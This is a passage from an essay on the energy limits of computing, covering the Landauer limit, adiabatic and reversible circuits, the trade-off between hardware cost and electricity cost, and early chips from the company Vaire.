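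Kurzweil used this idea in 2005 to argue that computing could eventually need almost no energy. He accepted that copying out answers and correcting errors would still release some heat. With one error in every ten billion operations, for example, energy use could fall by a factor of at most about ten billion.

Today's chips are so far above the Landauer limit that reversibility might seem irrelevant to them. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the limit, but explains why reversible logic could help much sooner. An ordinary gate connects a wire to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV² as heat, however slowly it switches. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually, over a time T, and loses only

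(RC / T) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path. When the voltage comes down again, the charge flows back into the supply. If the ramp lasts 100 times as long as RC, the loss is a fiftieth of the ordinary one, a gain of 5.6 doublings.

The charge can return only if the circuit still holds the information that opened its path. If the gate has erased that information, the charge drains away and releases about a million times the Landauer minimum as heat. Markov doubted that reversible logic would help ordinary chips, because 30 to 60 percent of their energy goes into wires and repeaters (amplifiers that boost signals along the way). An adiabatic circuit can recover charge from its wires too, which answers part of his objection.

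Adiabatic circuits are slow, however, and most designs carry each signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also need several carefully timed power supplies that ramp up and down while wasting very little energy. Leakage limits how much the circuits can be slowed, since a slower operation gives each transistor longer to leak. Thornton thinks the method is unlikely to suit general-purpose processors and recommends it for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), a proposal for converting existing CMOS designs, also predicts that the converted chips will be larger.

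Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the same work as one fast chip for half the electricity. But the customer has to buy two chips, which at the H100's 2023 prices would add $30,000 of hardware to save $1,500 of electricity over five years.

More generally, let H be the cost of the hardware for a job at full speed and E the cost of its electricity. Running s times slower takes s times as much hardware, so the job costs

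Hs + E/s

This total is lowest when s = √(E/H), so slowing down saves money only if the electricity costs more than the chips. Slowing down could still make sense earlier where a data centre can't get more power at any price. If chips became very cheap, the lowest total would be 2√(HE). Reversible logic could therefore remove the minimum that electricity sets on the cost of computing, but hardware would have to get four times cheaper to halve that cost, so each doubling in price-performance would take two doublings in manufacturing.

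The hardware is at an early stage. Vaire, based in London, put a resonator (a circuit that passes energy back and forth) and some simple logic on its first chip, according to eeNews Europe. The chip was made with a 22-nanometre process, and Earley said the second one would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's view that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a test chip called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy in laboratory tests, according to Fudzilla's *Ice River chip promises to recycle energy instead of frying it away* (2025). That saving is half a doubling, or about eight months of growth. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called the company's latest component promising but said more demonstrators must follow.

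Cooling a computer is another way to lower the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269 °C. The Landauer limit at that temperature is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use about 71 joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the whole benefit, and real ones use several times more. The result is still impressive because ordinary chips are nowhere near the limit at any temperature.

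### One gain or a series of gains

If a transistor ten times better arrived in 2030 and then improved no faster than silicon, it would move the curve forward by about four years and leave its slope unchanged. Silicon kept the curve going for decades because engineers could keep making the transistor smaller. A successor needs its own series of improvements, each ready about 16 months after the last.

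Nanotubes could offer some of that. The H100 has one transistor for roughly every 10,000 square nanometres, a square 100 nanometres on a side. If nanotube transistors eventually fitted into squares 10 nanometres on a side, as Kurzweil's cubic inch assumes, density in a single layer would rise a hundredfold, or another 6.6 doublings. But Bharadwaj and colleagues note that electrons start to tunnel from source to drain once a silicon channel is shorter than about 5 nanometres, and nanotubes face the same kind of leakage. Unless energy per operation also fell a hundredfold, most of the extra transistors would have to run slowly or stay off.

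This estimate would change if someone built a complete circuit, such as a multiplier with its wiring and power supply, that used about 10^-18 joules for a 4-bit operation at room temperature. That is about 1/45,000 of the H100's figure, enough for 15 doublings in energy efficiency. Thirty reliable switches would use nearly all of that energy before any wires were charged, so the circuit would almost certainly have to be reversible. It would also have to be very cheap, because reversible circuits are slow and therefore useful only in large numbers. Twenty-five doublings from the H100 would require an operation to use only 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. No conventional circuit, whatever its material, could achieve that at room temperature, because it is less than half the minimum heat released by erasing a single bit.
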